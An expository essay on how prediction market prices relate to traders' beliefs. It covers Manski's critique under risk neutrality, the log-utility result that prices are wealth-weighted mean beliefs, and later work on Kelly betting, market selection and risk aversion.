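# Prediction market prices as wealth-weighted beliefs

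## Manski's critique: what a price reveals if traders are risk-neutral

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The simplest contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Researchers at the University of Iowa have run small markets on American elections, now called the Iowa Electronic Markets, since 1988. Commercial exchanges followed, first TradeSports and later Polymarket and Kalshi, handling more money and covering many more kinds of event. When a contract on a candidate's victory trades at 70 cents, traders, journalists and many economists infer that the candidate has a 70% chance of winning.

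That reading needs an argument, because a price comes from buying and selling. Traders who think the contract is worth more than 70 cents buy it, and those who think it is worth less take the other side, which amounts to paying 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event does not happen. (The two contracts together always pay $1, so their prices should add up to $1.) The equilibrium price is defined as the price at which traders want to buy as many contracts as they want to sell, and this definition does not involve probability.

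The usual name for the price, "market probability", also conflates two comparisons. The first is between the price and the mean belief of traders, where a trader's belief is the probability that trader gives to the event. The second is between prices and outcomes. Prices are calibrated if they match how often the events happen, so that, for example, 30% of all contracts priced at 30 cents pay out. Prices can equal mean beliefs without being calibrated. If every trader gives a fair coin a 0.7 chance of landing heads, the price of heads will be 0.70, but heads will come up half the time. Prices can also be calibrated when the average trader is badly wrong, if the people with most of the money know better.

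### The informal case for "market probabilities"

Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992), the founders of the Iowa market, described its first run in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*. The 192 traders put up a total of $4,967, and the prices came within one percentage point of George Bush's margin of victory in 1988. Those contracts paid out in proportion to vote share, but a footnote added that an all-or-nothing contract would predict each candidate's probability of winning. The founders took their results as support for the "Hayek hypothesis" that markets can work well even if the participants know very little, and conceded that Friedrich Hayek had never clearly specified how. Their own explanation was that a few "marginal traders", relatively free of bias, kept buying and selling close to the equilibrium price. This may well explain why a price is accurate, but it does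 not show that the price equals any particular probability.

Hayek's argument does not either, because it is about the use of resources. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) considered what happens when tin becomes scarce. Its users need not know the cause, because the higher price is enough to make them economize, and the resulting allocation is one that a single fully informed mind might have chosen. Applying this argument to the chance that Bush beats Dukakis takes a further step.

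A more modern version appeals to the efficient markets hypothesis, which holds that a price already reflects all the information traders have. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) says that in a truly efficient prediction market, the price would be the best predictor of the event, and no combination of polls or other information could improve on it. But Wolfers and Zitzewitz thought literal efficiency unlikely, and they warned that the market's expectation can differ from its participants' expectations. They also read the price of an all-or-nothing contract as a probability only on the assumption that traders are risk-neutral.

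In March 2004 the Northwestern University economist Charles Manski circulated a working paper, *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, that asked what prices reveal about beliefs if traders are risk-neutral. Manski (2004) complained that researchers had been "uncomfortably vague" about why a price should be a probability. The final version, which Manski (2005) completed under the same title for *Economics Letters*, quotes both Hayek and the sentence on efficient markets as examples of this vagueness.

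### How much a trader stakes

Manski's critique depends on how much traders bet. A risk-neutral trader cares only about expected money. If the price is π and the trader's belief is q, a dollar buys 1/π contracts, each worth q in expectation, so it returns q/π on average. That is more than a dollar whenever q exceeds π. Every additional dollar has the same expected return, so the trader stakes the whole budget even if q is only slightly above π.

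Few people bet like this, for a reason that Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, spell out: one loss takes everything, and over many such gambles the probability of bankruptcy approaches 1. The standard alternative is the Kelly criterion, the rule of staking the fraction of wealth that maximizes its expected rate of growth. A buyer who stakes a fraction f sees wealth multiplied by 1 + f(1 − π)/π if the event happens and by 1 − f if it does not. Maximizing the expected logarithm of that multiple gives

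f = (q − π)/(1 − π).

For a trader on the other side, the fraction is (π − q)/π. At a price of 0.40, a trader with a belief of 0.6 stakes a third of his wealth, and one with a belief of 0.41 stakes under 2%. A Kelly bettor therefore stakes more the further his belief is from the price, whereas a risk-neutral trader stakes the same amount however small the disagreement. Economists describe the Kelly bettor's behavior as log utility, meaning he values wealth by its logarithm.

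### The price is a share of the money

Manski's traders are risk-neutral, have fixed budgets and are price takers, which means that each ignores the effect of his own trades on the price. Let Y be all the money in the market and B the part that belongs to people whose belief exceeds the price. Those people spend all of B on the contract and get B/π of them. Everyone else spends Y − B on the opposite contract, at 1 − π each. Every contract on one side needs a partner on the other, so in equilibrium

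B/π = (Y − B)/(1 − π), and hence π = B/Y.

The price equals the share of money held by traders who think the event's probability is higher than the price. Only one price satisfies this, because that share falls from all of the money to none as the price rises from 0 to 1. If budgets are also unrelated to beliefs, the share of money equals the share of traders, so a price of 0.75 means that 75% of traders think the probability is above 0.75.

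In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) work through a price of $0.33. At that price, a dollar buys three contracts on the event but only one and a half against it, so the market clears only when twice as much money is bet against the event as on it. Two thirds of traders must therefore have beliefs below 0.33, which makes the price the 67th percentile of beliefs rather than their mean or median.

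Mukhtar Ali had derived the same equation long before, in "Probability and Utility Estimates for Racetrack Bettors" (1977), and Manski, who derived it independently, credits him. The result is easier to see at a racetrack that pools all bets and returns all the money to the winners, because the price of a bet on a horse is the share of the pool bet on that horse. Ali assumed that everyone bets the same amount, which Manski could relax. Ali also applied the equation to how often horses win. When the price is above one half, most bettors think the horse's chances are better than the price, and when it is below one half, most think they are worse. If the typical bettor is right, favorites will win more often than their prices imply and longshots less often. Racetrack data had already shown this pattern, called the favorite-longshot bias. But the equation doesn't imply that the typical bettor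 is right, which is an extra assumption about the accuracy of beliefs.

In a market of three traders, for example, one might have $300 and a belief of 0.1, while the other two have $100 each and beliefs of 0.6 and 0.9. At a price of 0.40, the two optimists spend their $200 on 500 contracts, and the pessimist spends $300 taking the other side of those 500 contracts at 60 cents each. The market clears, and 0.40 is the optimists' share of the $500. The mean belief, counting each trader once, is 0.533. Two of the three traders think the event is more likely than the price implies, so the version of the equation that counts people fails here, because the pessimist has more money than the others. Manski handles such cases by counting dollars instead of traders.

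The beliefs in this example can change a lot without changing the price. If the pessimist's belief rises from 0.1 to 0.39 and both optimists' beliefs rise to 0.99, all three still stake everything on the same side, so the price stays at 0.40 even though the mean belief is now 0.79.

### How far the mean belief can lie from the price

Manski worked out the limits of this slack for the case where budgets are unrelated to beliefs. A share π of traders must then be above the price and a share 1 − π below it. To make the mean belief as low as possible, put everyone in the lower group at 0 and everyone in the upper group only just above π. The mean comes to (1 − π) × 0 + π × π, or π². To make it as high as possible, put the lower group just below π and the upper group at 1, which gives (1 − π) × π + π × 1, or 2π − π². The mean belief can take any value between the two. (In their appendix Wolfers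 and Zitzewitz print the right bounds but swap the two groups' weights in the distribution for the upper one.)

At a price of 0.5 the mean belief can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. At 0.7 the range is 0.49 to 0.91. The economist Eric Rasmusen set out the second case on his blog, and Rasmusen (2004), in *The Predictions of Prediction Markets*, gives three populations that all produce a price of 0.70. In each of them 30% of traders bet against the event and 70% bet on it:

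| Belief of the 30% | Belief of the 70% | Mean belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | just above 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| just below 0.70 | 1 | 0.91 |

Manski's example came from the run-up to the Iraq war. In early October 2002, a TradeSports contract that would pay if Saddam Hussein lost power by June 2003 traded at 0.75. Andrew Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz had interpreted such prices as the probability of war. Under Manski's assumptions, the traders' mean belief was between 0.56 and 0.94.

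The width of the range is 2π(1 − π), which shrinks toward either end, and Manski concluded that prices near 0 or 1 are very informative about the mean belief. This is right in absolute terms, but for rare events the range is still wide in relative terms. At a price of 0.05, the mean belief could be as low as 0.0025 or as high as 0.0975, which is 39 times as large. The mean belief gets near these extremes only in unusual populations, where whole blocs of traders are certain of the outcome, but the price alone cannot rule such populations out. The price also doesn't show how much traders disagree, since a price of 0.70 is compatible both with near-unanimity around 0.70 and with two camps that are certain of opposite outcomes.

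Manski showed that the price stays the same when traders learn moderately from it. Suppose each trader, on seeing the price, moves to a weighted average of the price and his original belief. In the three-trader market, moving halfway toward 0.40 changes beliefs of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.65. No belief crosses the price, so each trader stays on the same side and, being risk-neutral, stakes the same amount. The price therefore remains 0.40, although the mean belief falls from 0.533 to 0.467.

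The argument fails if some traders learn enough from the price to switch sides. Proofs that a price can reflect everything traders know, such as Sanford Grossman's 1976 proof, assume that traders start with the same beliefs, see different evidence and know how everyone else's evidence arises. Manski assumed none of this. His result allows some markets to be efficient, but only under further conditions like these, because trade alone does not make a market efficient.

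### The replies of September 2004

The paper reached a wider public through the economics blog Marginal Revolution, when a contract on George W. Bush's re-election was selling for about 0.70. In a post there, *The Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Michael Stastny reported that this price was consistent with a mean belief anywhere from 0.49 to 0.91. He objected that if Manski could find a bias in prices, Manski should be able to make money from it, and his trading would then correct the price. That objection would apply to a claim that prices differ from how often events happen, but Manski had claimed that prices can differ from traders' mean belief. Nobody can profit from that difference unless the mean belief is closer to the truth than the price is.

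Alex Tabarrok saw this and gave the better reply in Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean*. He granted that the price is not the mean belief, then asked, "But who said it was?" He argued that proponents claim only that the price is a good forecast, perhaps the best available, and that Manski had not shown that any other way of combining people's information forecasts better. This is correct. Manski did recommend asking people for their probabilities directly, with payments for accuracy if need be, but offered no evidence that such surveys would beat the market.

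Still, Tabarrok's reply leaves a good deal unanswered. Some proponents had claimed more than he allowed. Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, for example, had written in 2003 that markets "aggregate opinions". The best available forecast also need not equal the event's probability. If events priced at 0.70 happened 80% of the time, the price might beat every poll and still misstate the odds. Tabarrok also gave no reason why a price that reflects how much money is on each side should track how often events happen. Without one, the case rests on the record of past markets. A good record on presidential elections is weak evidence about contracts on wars.

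Other critics questioned the assumption that traders stake everything. Daniel Davies (2004), in *What do IEM prices actually mean?*, pointed out that the Iowa market fills orders from a list of standing offers, so a large buyer pays a higher price as he buys more. A trader with $500 who thinks a contract is worth 55 cents may spend all of it, while one who thinks it is worth 52 stops after $150, when the cheaper offers run out. The amount a trader stakes then depends on how much he thinks the contract is worth, and Davies guessed that Manski's bounds were too wide, though he did not calculate by how much. One of his readers objected that the second trader would use the rest of his money to leave a bid at 52 cents. In the final version of his paper, Manski also notes that a risk-averse trader may stake only part of his budget. He reports that if all traders have log utility, the price is their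 budget-weighted mean belief.

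## The 2004–2006 replies: log utility and the wealth-weighted mean

Manski mentioned the log-utility result only in passing, but two later papers based their replies to him on it. Gjerstad's *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* included a proof by October 2004, seven months after Manski's working paper. Wolfers and Zitzewitz finished a first draft that November and revised it until April 2006. Both papers keep Manski's price takers with differing beliefs but drop the assumption that they are risk-neutral.

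### From demand to price

Suppose a trader with wealth y and belief q buys x contracts at a price of π. He ends up with y + x(1 − π) if the event happens and y − xπ if it does not. With log utility, he chooses x to maximize

q ln(y + x(1 − π)) + (1 − q) ln(y − xπ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives q(1 − π)/(y + x(1 − π)) = (1 − q)π/(y − xπ), and solving for x gives

x = y(q − π)/(π(1 − π)).

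A negative x means that he takes the other side. This is the Kelly stake again, counted in contracts instead of dollars.

Demand is therefore linear in belief: a trader who is 20 points away from the price wants twice as many contracts as an equally rich trader who is 10 points away. The factor π(1 − π) is the same for everyone, so it cancels when total demand is zero. What remains is Σ yᵢ(qᵢ − π) = 0, or

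π = Σ yᵢqᵢ / Σ yᵢ.

The price is the wealth-weighted mean belief, whatever the distribution of beliefs looks like.

In the three-trader market from the previous section, the wealth-weighted mean is (300 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.9)/500 = 0.36. At that price the traders demand about −339, +104 and +234 contracts, which sum to zero up to rounding. The pessimist stakes $217 of his $300, and the optimists stake $38 and $84. If the three beliefs rise to 0.39, 0.99 and 0.99, the price rises to 0.63 with log utility, whereas it stayed at 0.40 with risk-neutral traders.

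The plain mean belief in this market is 0.533, far above 0.36, because the richest trader is also the most pessimistic. Gjerstad and Wolfers and Zitzewitz get a price equal to the plain mean by assuming that wealth and belief are independent. He and Treich (2012), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Prediction Market Accuracy*, give the exact correction:

π = mean belief + Cov(belief, wealth)/mean wealth.

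For the three traders the second term is −0.173. The result requires only that wealth and belief be uncorrelated, which is weaker than independence, because the term is then zero. An outsider who knows only that richer traders tend to be more optimistic can infer that the price is above the plain mean.

This result also assumes that traders have no other financial stake in the event. In a model by He and Treich, log-utility traders with equal wealth w will each gain an amount Δ from elsewhere if the event happens. The traders sell contracts to insure against the event not happening, which lowers the price to wq̄/(w + Δ(1 − q̄)), where q̄ is the mean belief. If each trader has $100 and stands to gain $50, a mean belief of 0.50 produces a price of 0.40. Outside stakes cancel out if they average zero and are unrelated to beliefs, but that may not be true in a market on a recession or a war.

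The exact result also requires an all-or-nothing contract. In another of their examples, the contract pays $1, $2 or $3, and two log-utility traders have $1 each. One thinks the contract is worth $2.00 on average and the other $2.50, but it trades at $2.227, slightly below the wealth-weighted mean of $2.25. The result is therefore not exact for contracts that pay in proportion to a quantity, such as the vote-share contracts of the first Iowa market.

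So far, the argument relates the price only to traders' beliefs. To relate it to outcomes, Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that each trader's belief is a noisy signal of the event's true probability. If the noise is normally distributed, the mean of the signals is an efficient estimate of that probability, and so is the price. This is reasonable to expect when traders' errors are unrelated, but under log utility any error they all share appears in full in the price.

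They also sketch a market in which everyone holds the same belief and trades for fun. The price then equals that belief, provided that enough people will take the other side when, for example, Red Sox fans all want to bet on their team. This may describe some small markets fairly well, but it leaves no differing beliefs for the market to combine.

### Earlier versions of the result

The log-utility result was already about thirty years old in the economics of securities markets. Norman (2026), in *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs*, credits it to papers by Mark Rubinstein from 1974 and 1976. Rubinstein showed that a market of log-utility investors behaves like a single investor whose "consensus belief" is a weighted arithmetic average of their beliefs. Norman distinguishes this from the 1974 paper's "composite beliefs", which are the special case of an unweighted average.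 Beygelzimer and colleagues describe their short proof for Kelly bettors as a simplified version of Rubinstein's and also cite Pennock's 1999 thesis and a 2001 report by Pennock and Michael Wellman.

Pennock and Wellman, working in computer science, wanted a way to combine the opinions of many software agents that have no reason to be honest. Pennock (2000) wrote in a dissertation announcement that the equilibrium prices of a securities market serve as "consensus beliefs", and that these prices match standard formulas for averaging opinions when traders have suitably similar utility functions.

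Which formula they match depends on the utility function. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, a paper they first presented in 1997, assume exponential utility, −e^(−cy), where c measures the trader's aversion to risk. A trader's demand is then

x = (1/c) ln[ q(1 − π) / ((1 − q)π) ].

Wealth does not appear in this expression. The equilibrium price is a normalized geometric mean of the traders' beliefs. One product multiplies the traders' probabilities that the event will happen, each raised to a power, and a second does the same with their probabilities that it will not. The price is the first product divided by the sum of the two. Each trader's power is that trader's share of total risk tolerance, where a trader's risk tolerance is 1/c. If the pessimist in the three-trader market is a third as risk-averse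 as each of the others, so that he again has three fifths of the weight, the price is about 0.31 instead of 0.36.

The paper is therefore a precursor of the general idea but not of the wealth-weighted mean. It also gives a reason for caution, because a small change in the assumed attitude to risk replaces one kind of average with another. It isn't obvious that the arithmetic mean is the right one to use. Statisticians had long argued about how to choose the weights for either kind, and Pennock and Wellman thought markets had an advantage because the weights come from the traders' own behavior.

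They also clarify the role of learning. Their traders do not revise their beliefs in response to prices, but the results describe only the equilibrium, so one can equally well read the beliefs as those that traders hold after seeing the price. On this reading, the price under log utility is an average of opinions that the market may already have influenced.

### More or less caution than log utility

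Economists usually measure caution by relative risk aversion, γ. A risk-neutral trader has γ = 0, log utility is γ = 1, and higher values mean smaller bets. Gjerstad derives the demand of a trader with any positive γ. With R as shorthand, his formula comes to

x = y(R − 1)/(1 − π + πR), where R = [ q(1 − π) / ((1 − q)π) ]^(1/γ).

The expression in square brackets compares the trader's odds with the market's. R is the trader's target ratio of wealth if the event happens to wealth if it does not. At γ = 1 the formula simplifies to the linear one above, and at every other value of γ demand is a curved function of belief.

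An example with two traders shows the curve's effect. Each has $100, and their beliefs are 0.1 and 0.3, so their mean belief is 0.20. The table shows what they would do at a price of 0.20 and where the market would actually clear.

| γ | Contracts the optimist buys at 0.20 | Contracts the pessimist sells at 0.20 | Equilibrium price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 125 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 140 | 96 | 0.219 |
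| 1 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 19 | 25 | 0.186 |

Two opposing effects act on the price. Bold traders who bet against a longshot run short of money first, because a dollar buys only one and a quarter contracts against the event at 80 cents, compared with five on it at 20 cents. This pulls the price up toward 0.5. Cautious traders stay well within their budgets, and for them the comparison of odds matters more. The market's odds are 1 to 4. The pessimist's odds of 1 to 9 differ from the market's by a factor of 2.25, while the optimist's odds of 3 to 7 differ by a factor of only 1.7. The pessimist therefore trades more, and the price falls toward 0. With log utility the two effects cancel exactly. As γ rises without limit, the price in this market approaches 0.179, the geometric mean that exponential utility produces.

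In the risk-neutral row, the optimist's 0.3 becomes the price and the pessimist has no effect on it. Pennock and Wellman recall that Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale studied a betting pool of this kind in 1959 and found that, of two bettors with equal budgets, the one with the more even probabilities can determine the price alone. Eisenberg and Gale called such results pathological.

Gjerstad proved that the direction of the gap holds generally when all traders have the same γ, wealth is independent of belief, and beliefs are distributed symmetrically around their mean. The price lies between the mean belief and 0.5 if γ is between ½ and 1, and also if γ is zero or negative (negative values describe people who like risk). If γ is above 1, the price lies between the mean belief and whichever of 0 or 1 is nearer. His method of proof doesn't work for values between 0 and ½, where he had only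 numerical evidence that the price is also pulled toward 0.5. When the mean belief is 0.5, symmetry makes the price equal the mean belief at any γ.

This gave Gjerstad a new explanation of the favorite-longshot bias. Ali and others had attributed it to bettors who enjoy risk, but most people do not. If γ is below 1, even risk-averse traders will price longshots above their mean belief and favorites below it. In the table's second row, for example, the contract costs 21.9 cents, but it will pay out only 20% of the time if the mean belief of 0.20 is accurate. The explanation depends on the mean belief being accurate, just as Ali's argument depended on the typical bettor being right. If γ is above 1 and mean beliefs are accurate, longshots will instead be too cheap.

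### How large the gap is

The size of the gap between price and mean belief matters more to a defense of market probabilities than its direction. Gjerstad computed prices for beliefs with a single peak, which he considered more plausible than Manski's two blocs. In one set of examples, the distribution of beliefs is a parabola spanning 60 to 100 percentage points, with means from 0.3 to 0.7. For γ between 0.68 and 0.97, an estimate Lars Hansen and Kenneth Singleton published in 1982, the price stays within 0.8 cents of the mean belief. The gap is even smaller for several lopsided distributions he tried.

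Wolfers and Zitzewitz spread beliefs evenly over a range of 10 percentage points and varied risk aversion, γ, from 0 to 20. The price was typically within a percentage point of the mean belief, though the gap was larger for risk-neutral traders. Doubling the range widened the gaps, but they stayed small for ordinary levels of risk aversion. The gaps were largest near 0 and 1. This is partly an artifact of the simulation, which moved any belief below 0 or above 1 to the boundary and so created a clump of traders who were certain of the outcome.

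These results are less reassuring than they look, because the simulated traders hardly disagree. Uniform spreads of 10 and 20 points have standard deviations of 2.9 and 5.8 points. The beliefs that Wolfers and Zitzewitz examine later in the same paper are far more dispersed, with standard deviations of 14 to 28 points in one case and 25 in another. Gjerstad's wider distributions are a better guide, but they cover only means from 0.3 to 0.7, where every model does well.

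### Evidence on beliefs and caution

The first of Wolfers and Zitzewitz's three sources of field data was the TradeSports contract on George W. Bush's re-election, which was priced at $0.55 on the eve of the 2004 election. Polls at the time found that about 62% of the public expected Bush to win. If traders resembled the public, about 62% of their beliefs were above 0.5. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed a shape for the distribution of beliefs (normal, beta or uniform) and a utility function, and solved for the one distribution that fit both the poll and the price. Across all combinations of shape and utility function, the implied mean belief was between 0.542 and 0.586.

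Manski's bounds for a price of 0.55 are 0.30 and 0.80, so this is a great improvement, but little of the improvement comes from log utility. Assuming risk-neutral traders, as Manski does, gives means of 0.571 to 0.586, only two to four percentage points from the price. Most of the narrowing comes from the poll and from the assumption that beliefs follow one of three smooth distributions. The price was also close to 0.5, where the choice of utility function makes the least difference.

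The second source was Probability Football, a free contest in which players stated the probability that each team would win its National Football League game. It supplied 1.4 million reports from four seasons, with an average of 1,320 players per game. Players earned the most points on average by reporting their true beliefs, although cash prizes for the top three tempted some to exaggerate. Wolfers and Zitzewitz dropped the roughly 40% of players who answered 0 or 1 in at least a tenth of their games.

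They then compared the remaining reports with real-money market prices for the same games. Prices were close to the mean or median report, and where they differed from it, they were further from 0.5. This pattern fits γ above 1, and with the reports as input, their model fitted the actual prices best at γ = 5.

This pattern has other possible explanations. The contest players were not the traders, and if traders knew more about football, their prices would be more extreme than the average player's guess at any level of risk aversion. In 2003, two mock entrants that copied market prices finished seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000, so the average player clearly knew less than the market. The estimate is also sensitive to players who report certainty, some of whom remained in the data. At a price of 0.33 and γ = 5, a trader who is certain of the event buys as many contracts as 35 equally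 rich traders with a belief of 0.43. With log utility, the same trader would buy as many as about seven of them.

The third source, the Michigan Survey of Consumers, asked people for the probability that a diversified stock fund would rise by at least 10% in the next year. The average answer was 31%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. No contract on this exact event normally trades, so Wolfers and Zitzewitz estimated its price from options on the S&P 500 index. A γ of 1 or 2 fitted best. Their model assumes that the event affects traders' wealth only through the contract, but investors already own stocks, so a rise in the market also affects their wealth directly. As in He and Treich's example of outside stakes, this alone can lower the price below the mean belief, and the fitted γ includes that effect.

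Wolfers and Zitzewitz admit that this is not a robust way to measure risk aversion, and claim only that moderate risk aversion roughly fits the data while Manski's model does not. The data make it hard to believe that most people stake everything on any favorable bet, but they do not support log utility in particular. The largest of the three datasets suggests a level of risk aversion far from that of log utility.

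### Is Manski's case the worst case?

Manski had suggested that his assumptions might be a best case for reading prices as probabilities. Wolfers and Zitzewitz answer that his case is "in fact a worst-case scenario". This is true in their simulations, where risk-neutral traders always produce the largest gaps, but it is false as a general claim about what a price can reveal.

At a price of 0.05, Manski's upper bound on the mean belief is 0.0975. Suppose everyone has $100 and γ = 3, about 52% of traders have a belief of 0.30, and the other 48% are certain that the event will not happen. Those who are certain stake everything and sell 105 contracts each. The others think the contract is worth six times its price, but they are cautious and buy only 96 contracts each, for less than $5. The market clears at 0.05, but the mean belief is about 0.157, which is more than three times the price and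 well above Manski's bound.

The example still works if the doubters are not absolutely certain. If their belief is 0.001 instead of 0, the market clears at 0.05 with 44% of traders at 0.30, and the mean belief is still 0.133. Real populations rarely split like this, but Manski's bounds rest on equally strange populations, so the comparison is fair.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz made that comparison in an appendix, where they worked out bounds like Manski's for other utility functions. They found that the bounds are typically narrower than his, but conceded that substantially more risk aversion makes extreme prices "somewhat less informative". "Somewhat" understates the effect at a price of 5 cents. At γ = 5, the value that best fitted their football data, traders with beliefs of 0.30 and 0 can produce that price with a mean belief of about 0.20.

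## Later theory and experiment, 2012–2023

The replies to Manski covered only a single round of trading. They left open whether money moves over time toward traders with accurate beliefs, which would be a reason to trust a wealth-weighted mean, and whether any utility function besides the logarithm makes the price equal the mean belief.

### Wealth moves by Bayes' rule

Beygelzimer and colleagues answered the first question for a market of Kelly bettors. A buyer stakes a fraction f = (q − π)/(1 − π) of his wealth. If the event happens, his wealth grows by a factor of

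1 + f(1 − π)/π = 1 + (q − π)/π = q/π,

and if it does not, he keeps 1 − f = (1 − q)/(1 − π) of it. The same two factors apply to a trader on the other side.

This is Bayes' rule in another form. Suppose an observer treats each trader's belief as a hypothesis about the event and gives it a prior probability equal to the trader's share of the money. If the event happens, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by that trader's q and divides the result by the sum of these products, which is the price. The posterior probabilities equal the traders' new shares of the money.

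In the three-trader market, where the price is 0.36, the pessimist starts with $300 and the two optimists with $100 each. If the event happens, the pessimist has $83 and the optimists have $167 and $250. If all three then bet on another event of the same kind with the same beliefs, the price will be 0.667. If the first event does not happen, the pessimist has $422, the optimists have $62.50 and $15.60, and the next price is 0.1875. The price changes because the bets have moved money to the traders whose beliefs were closer to the outcome.

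Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such traders with equal wealth and fixed beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The event had a true probability of 0.5, and over 150 rounds the price closely followed the event's observed frequency up to that point. After 15 rounds, in which the event had happened 10 times, traders with beliefs near two thirds held most of the money. The distribution of wealth matched the posterior of a statistician who had started with a uniform prior.

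They also proved a guarantee that holds even if the event has no stable probability. It uses log loss, which charges a forecaster ln(1/π) when the event happens and ln(1/(1 − π)) when it does not. (Always answering 0.5 costs 0.69 per event.) Let L be the market's total loss over many events and Lᵢ the total loss of a trader who starts with a share wᵢ of the money. Each bet multiplies this trader's share by the ratio of his probability for the actual outcome to the market's. After all the bets his share is therefore wᵢe^(L − Lᵢ). No share can exceed 1, so

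L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

If the best trader starts with a millionth of the money, the market's total loss can exceed that trader's by at most 13.8, about the loss from forecasting 0.5 on twenty events. This limit does not depend on the number of events, so the average excess per event approaches zero as events accumulate.

The guarantee assumes a closed market, without fees, deposits or withdrawals, in which the best forecaster bets by the Kelly criterion. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that a Kelly bettor may take money from someone who forecasts better but bets badly, which will make the price less accurate.

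Many practitioners find full Kelly betting too volatile and use fractional Kelly, staking a fixed share λ of the prescribed amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that such a trader bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor with a belief of λq + (1 − λ)π, so staking less has the same effect as partly trusting the market price. The price is still a weighted mean of the original beliefs, with each trader's wealth multiplied by λ to give the weight. If everyone uses the same λ, the price in that round does not change. If only the pessimist in the three-trader market switches to half Kelly, his $300 counts as $150 and the price rises from 0.36 to 0.47.

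### When the best trader is wrong

A market that forecasts almost as well as its best trader can still be badly wrong if that trader is. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014) considered two traders with fixed beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8 who bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.6. They proved that under full Kelly betting, the trader with the lower expected log loss eventually gets all the money. The expected loss per round is 0.865 for the trader who believes 0.3 and 0.778 for the trader who believes 0.8, so the price converges to 0.8, which is 20 points too high.

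The two papers are consistent because the 2012 bound compares the market with its best trader, not with the true probability. In the earlier simulation, the price reached the true probability because some of the 100 random beliefs were sure to be close to it.

When Kets and colleagues reduced both traders' stakes to 1% of the Kelly amount, both survived and the average price was close to 0.60. That price corresponds to the pessimist holding 40% of the money on average and the optimist 60%, since 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.6.

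The reason is that full Kelly bettors with wrong beliefs bet too much. Suppose the optimist has nearly all the money and the price is about 0.80. The pessimist can then bet against the event by paying 20 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it doesn't happen. This is an excellent bet, because the contract pays out 40% of the time. But he believes it will pay out 70% of the time, so he stakes 62.5% of his wealth in every round. His wealth grows by a factor of 3.5 when he wins, but he loses most of it in the other 60% of rounds. His expected wealth rises, yet in the long run his actual wealth shrinks by about 8% per round. If he stakes only 1% of the Kelly amount, his wealth grows by about 0.6% per round. He wins money back from the optimist, and the price falls.

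Kets and colleagues supported the claim that the average price approaches the true probability as stakes approach zero only with simulations. Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, derived this limit using an approximation and found that the limit is a poor guide to ordinary betting. In a million repetitions of the market where traders stake 1% of the Kelly amount, they found small but statistically significant errors in the average price for many values of the true probability. The errors were much larger at half and quarter Kelly, which they considered realistic. A trader who stakes 1% of the Kelly amount is about as cautious as one with γ between 75 and 120, far above the value of 5 that fitted the football data.

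Their condition for survival is less demanding. In the example with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8, both traders survive if they stake less than about 85% of the Kelly amount. When both survive, the average price always has a lower expected log loss than either trader's belief, but it can be farther from the true probability than one of them. For example, with a true probability of 0.2, beliefs of 0.1 and 0.32, and stakes of 96% of Kelly, the average price is 0.319, so the pessimist's belief is closer.

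Since fractional Kelly amounts to partial trust in the price, these results also concern learning from the market. Dindo and Massari (2020), in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, found that if traders with opposite errors put enough weight on the market's consensus, the consensus becomes more accurate than the most accurate trader. But each trader must keep some weight on his own view. Bottazzi and Giachini describe a market of two traders in which one always adopts the last price as his belief. The price then drifts all the way to the other trader's belief, even if the imitator knew the true probability at the start.

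All of these survival results assume a long series of bets with the same true probability. Someone who gets rich betting on football may know little about wars, but his money will still affect the price when he bets on them.

### Only log utility gives the mean

The 2004–2006 papers had shown that log utility is sufficient for the price to equal the mean belief when wealth and belief are unrelated. *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) proved that it is also necessary. If all traders have the same wealth and utility function, only log utility makes the price equal the mean belief for every distribution of beliefs.

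Their proof looks at beliefs that lie close together, where the price equals the mean only if demand is a straight-line function of belief. At q = π, the curvature of demand is proportional to

(1 − 2π)(P − 2A), where A = −u″/u′ and P = −u‴/u″.

A is a trader's absolute risk aversion and P is what economists call prudence. For a trader with wealth y and relative risk aversion γ, A = γ/y and P = (γ + 1)/y, so P − 2A = (1 − γ)/y. This is zero only under log utility (γ = 1).

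For beliefs symmetric around their mean, the sign of the same expression gives the direction of the gap. This extends Gjerstad's result, that a γ below 1 pulls the price toward 0.5, to values of γ between 0 and ½, where he had only numerical evidence.

Without symmetry, the rule can fail. Suppose three quarters of traders have a belief of 0.1, the rest have a belief of 0.9, and γ is ½. The mean belief is 0.3, but the price is 0.272, so the longshot is underpriced. With γ = 2, the same beliefs produce a price of exactly 0.30. A price can therefore equal the mean belief by coincidence when traders do not have log utility, so a match in one market is weak evidence that they do.

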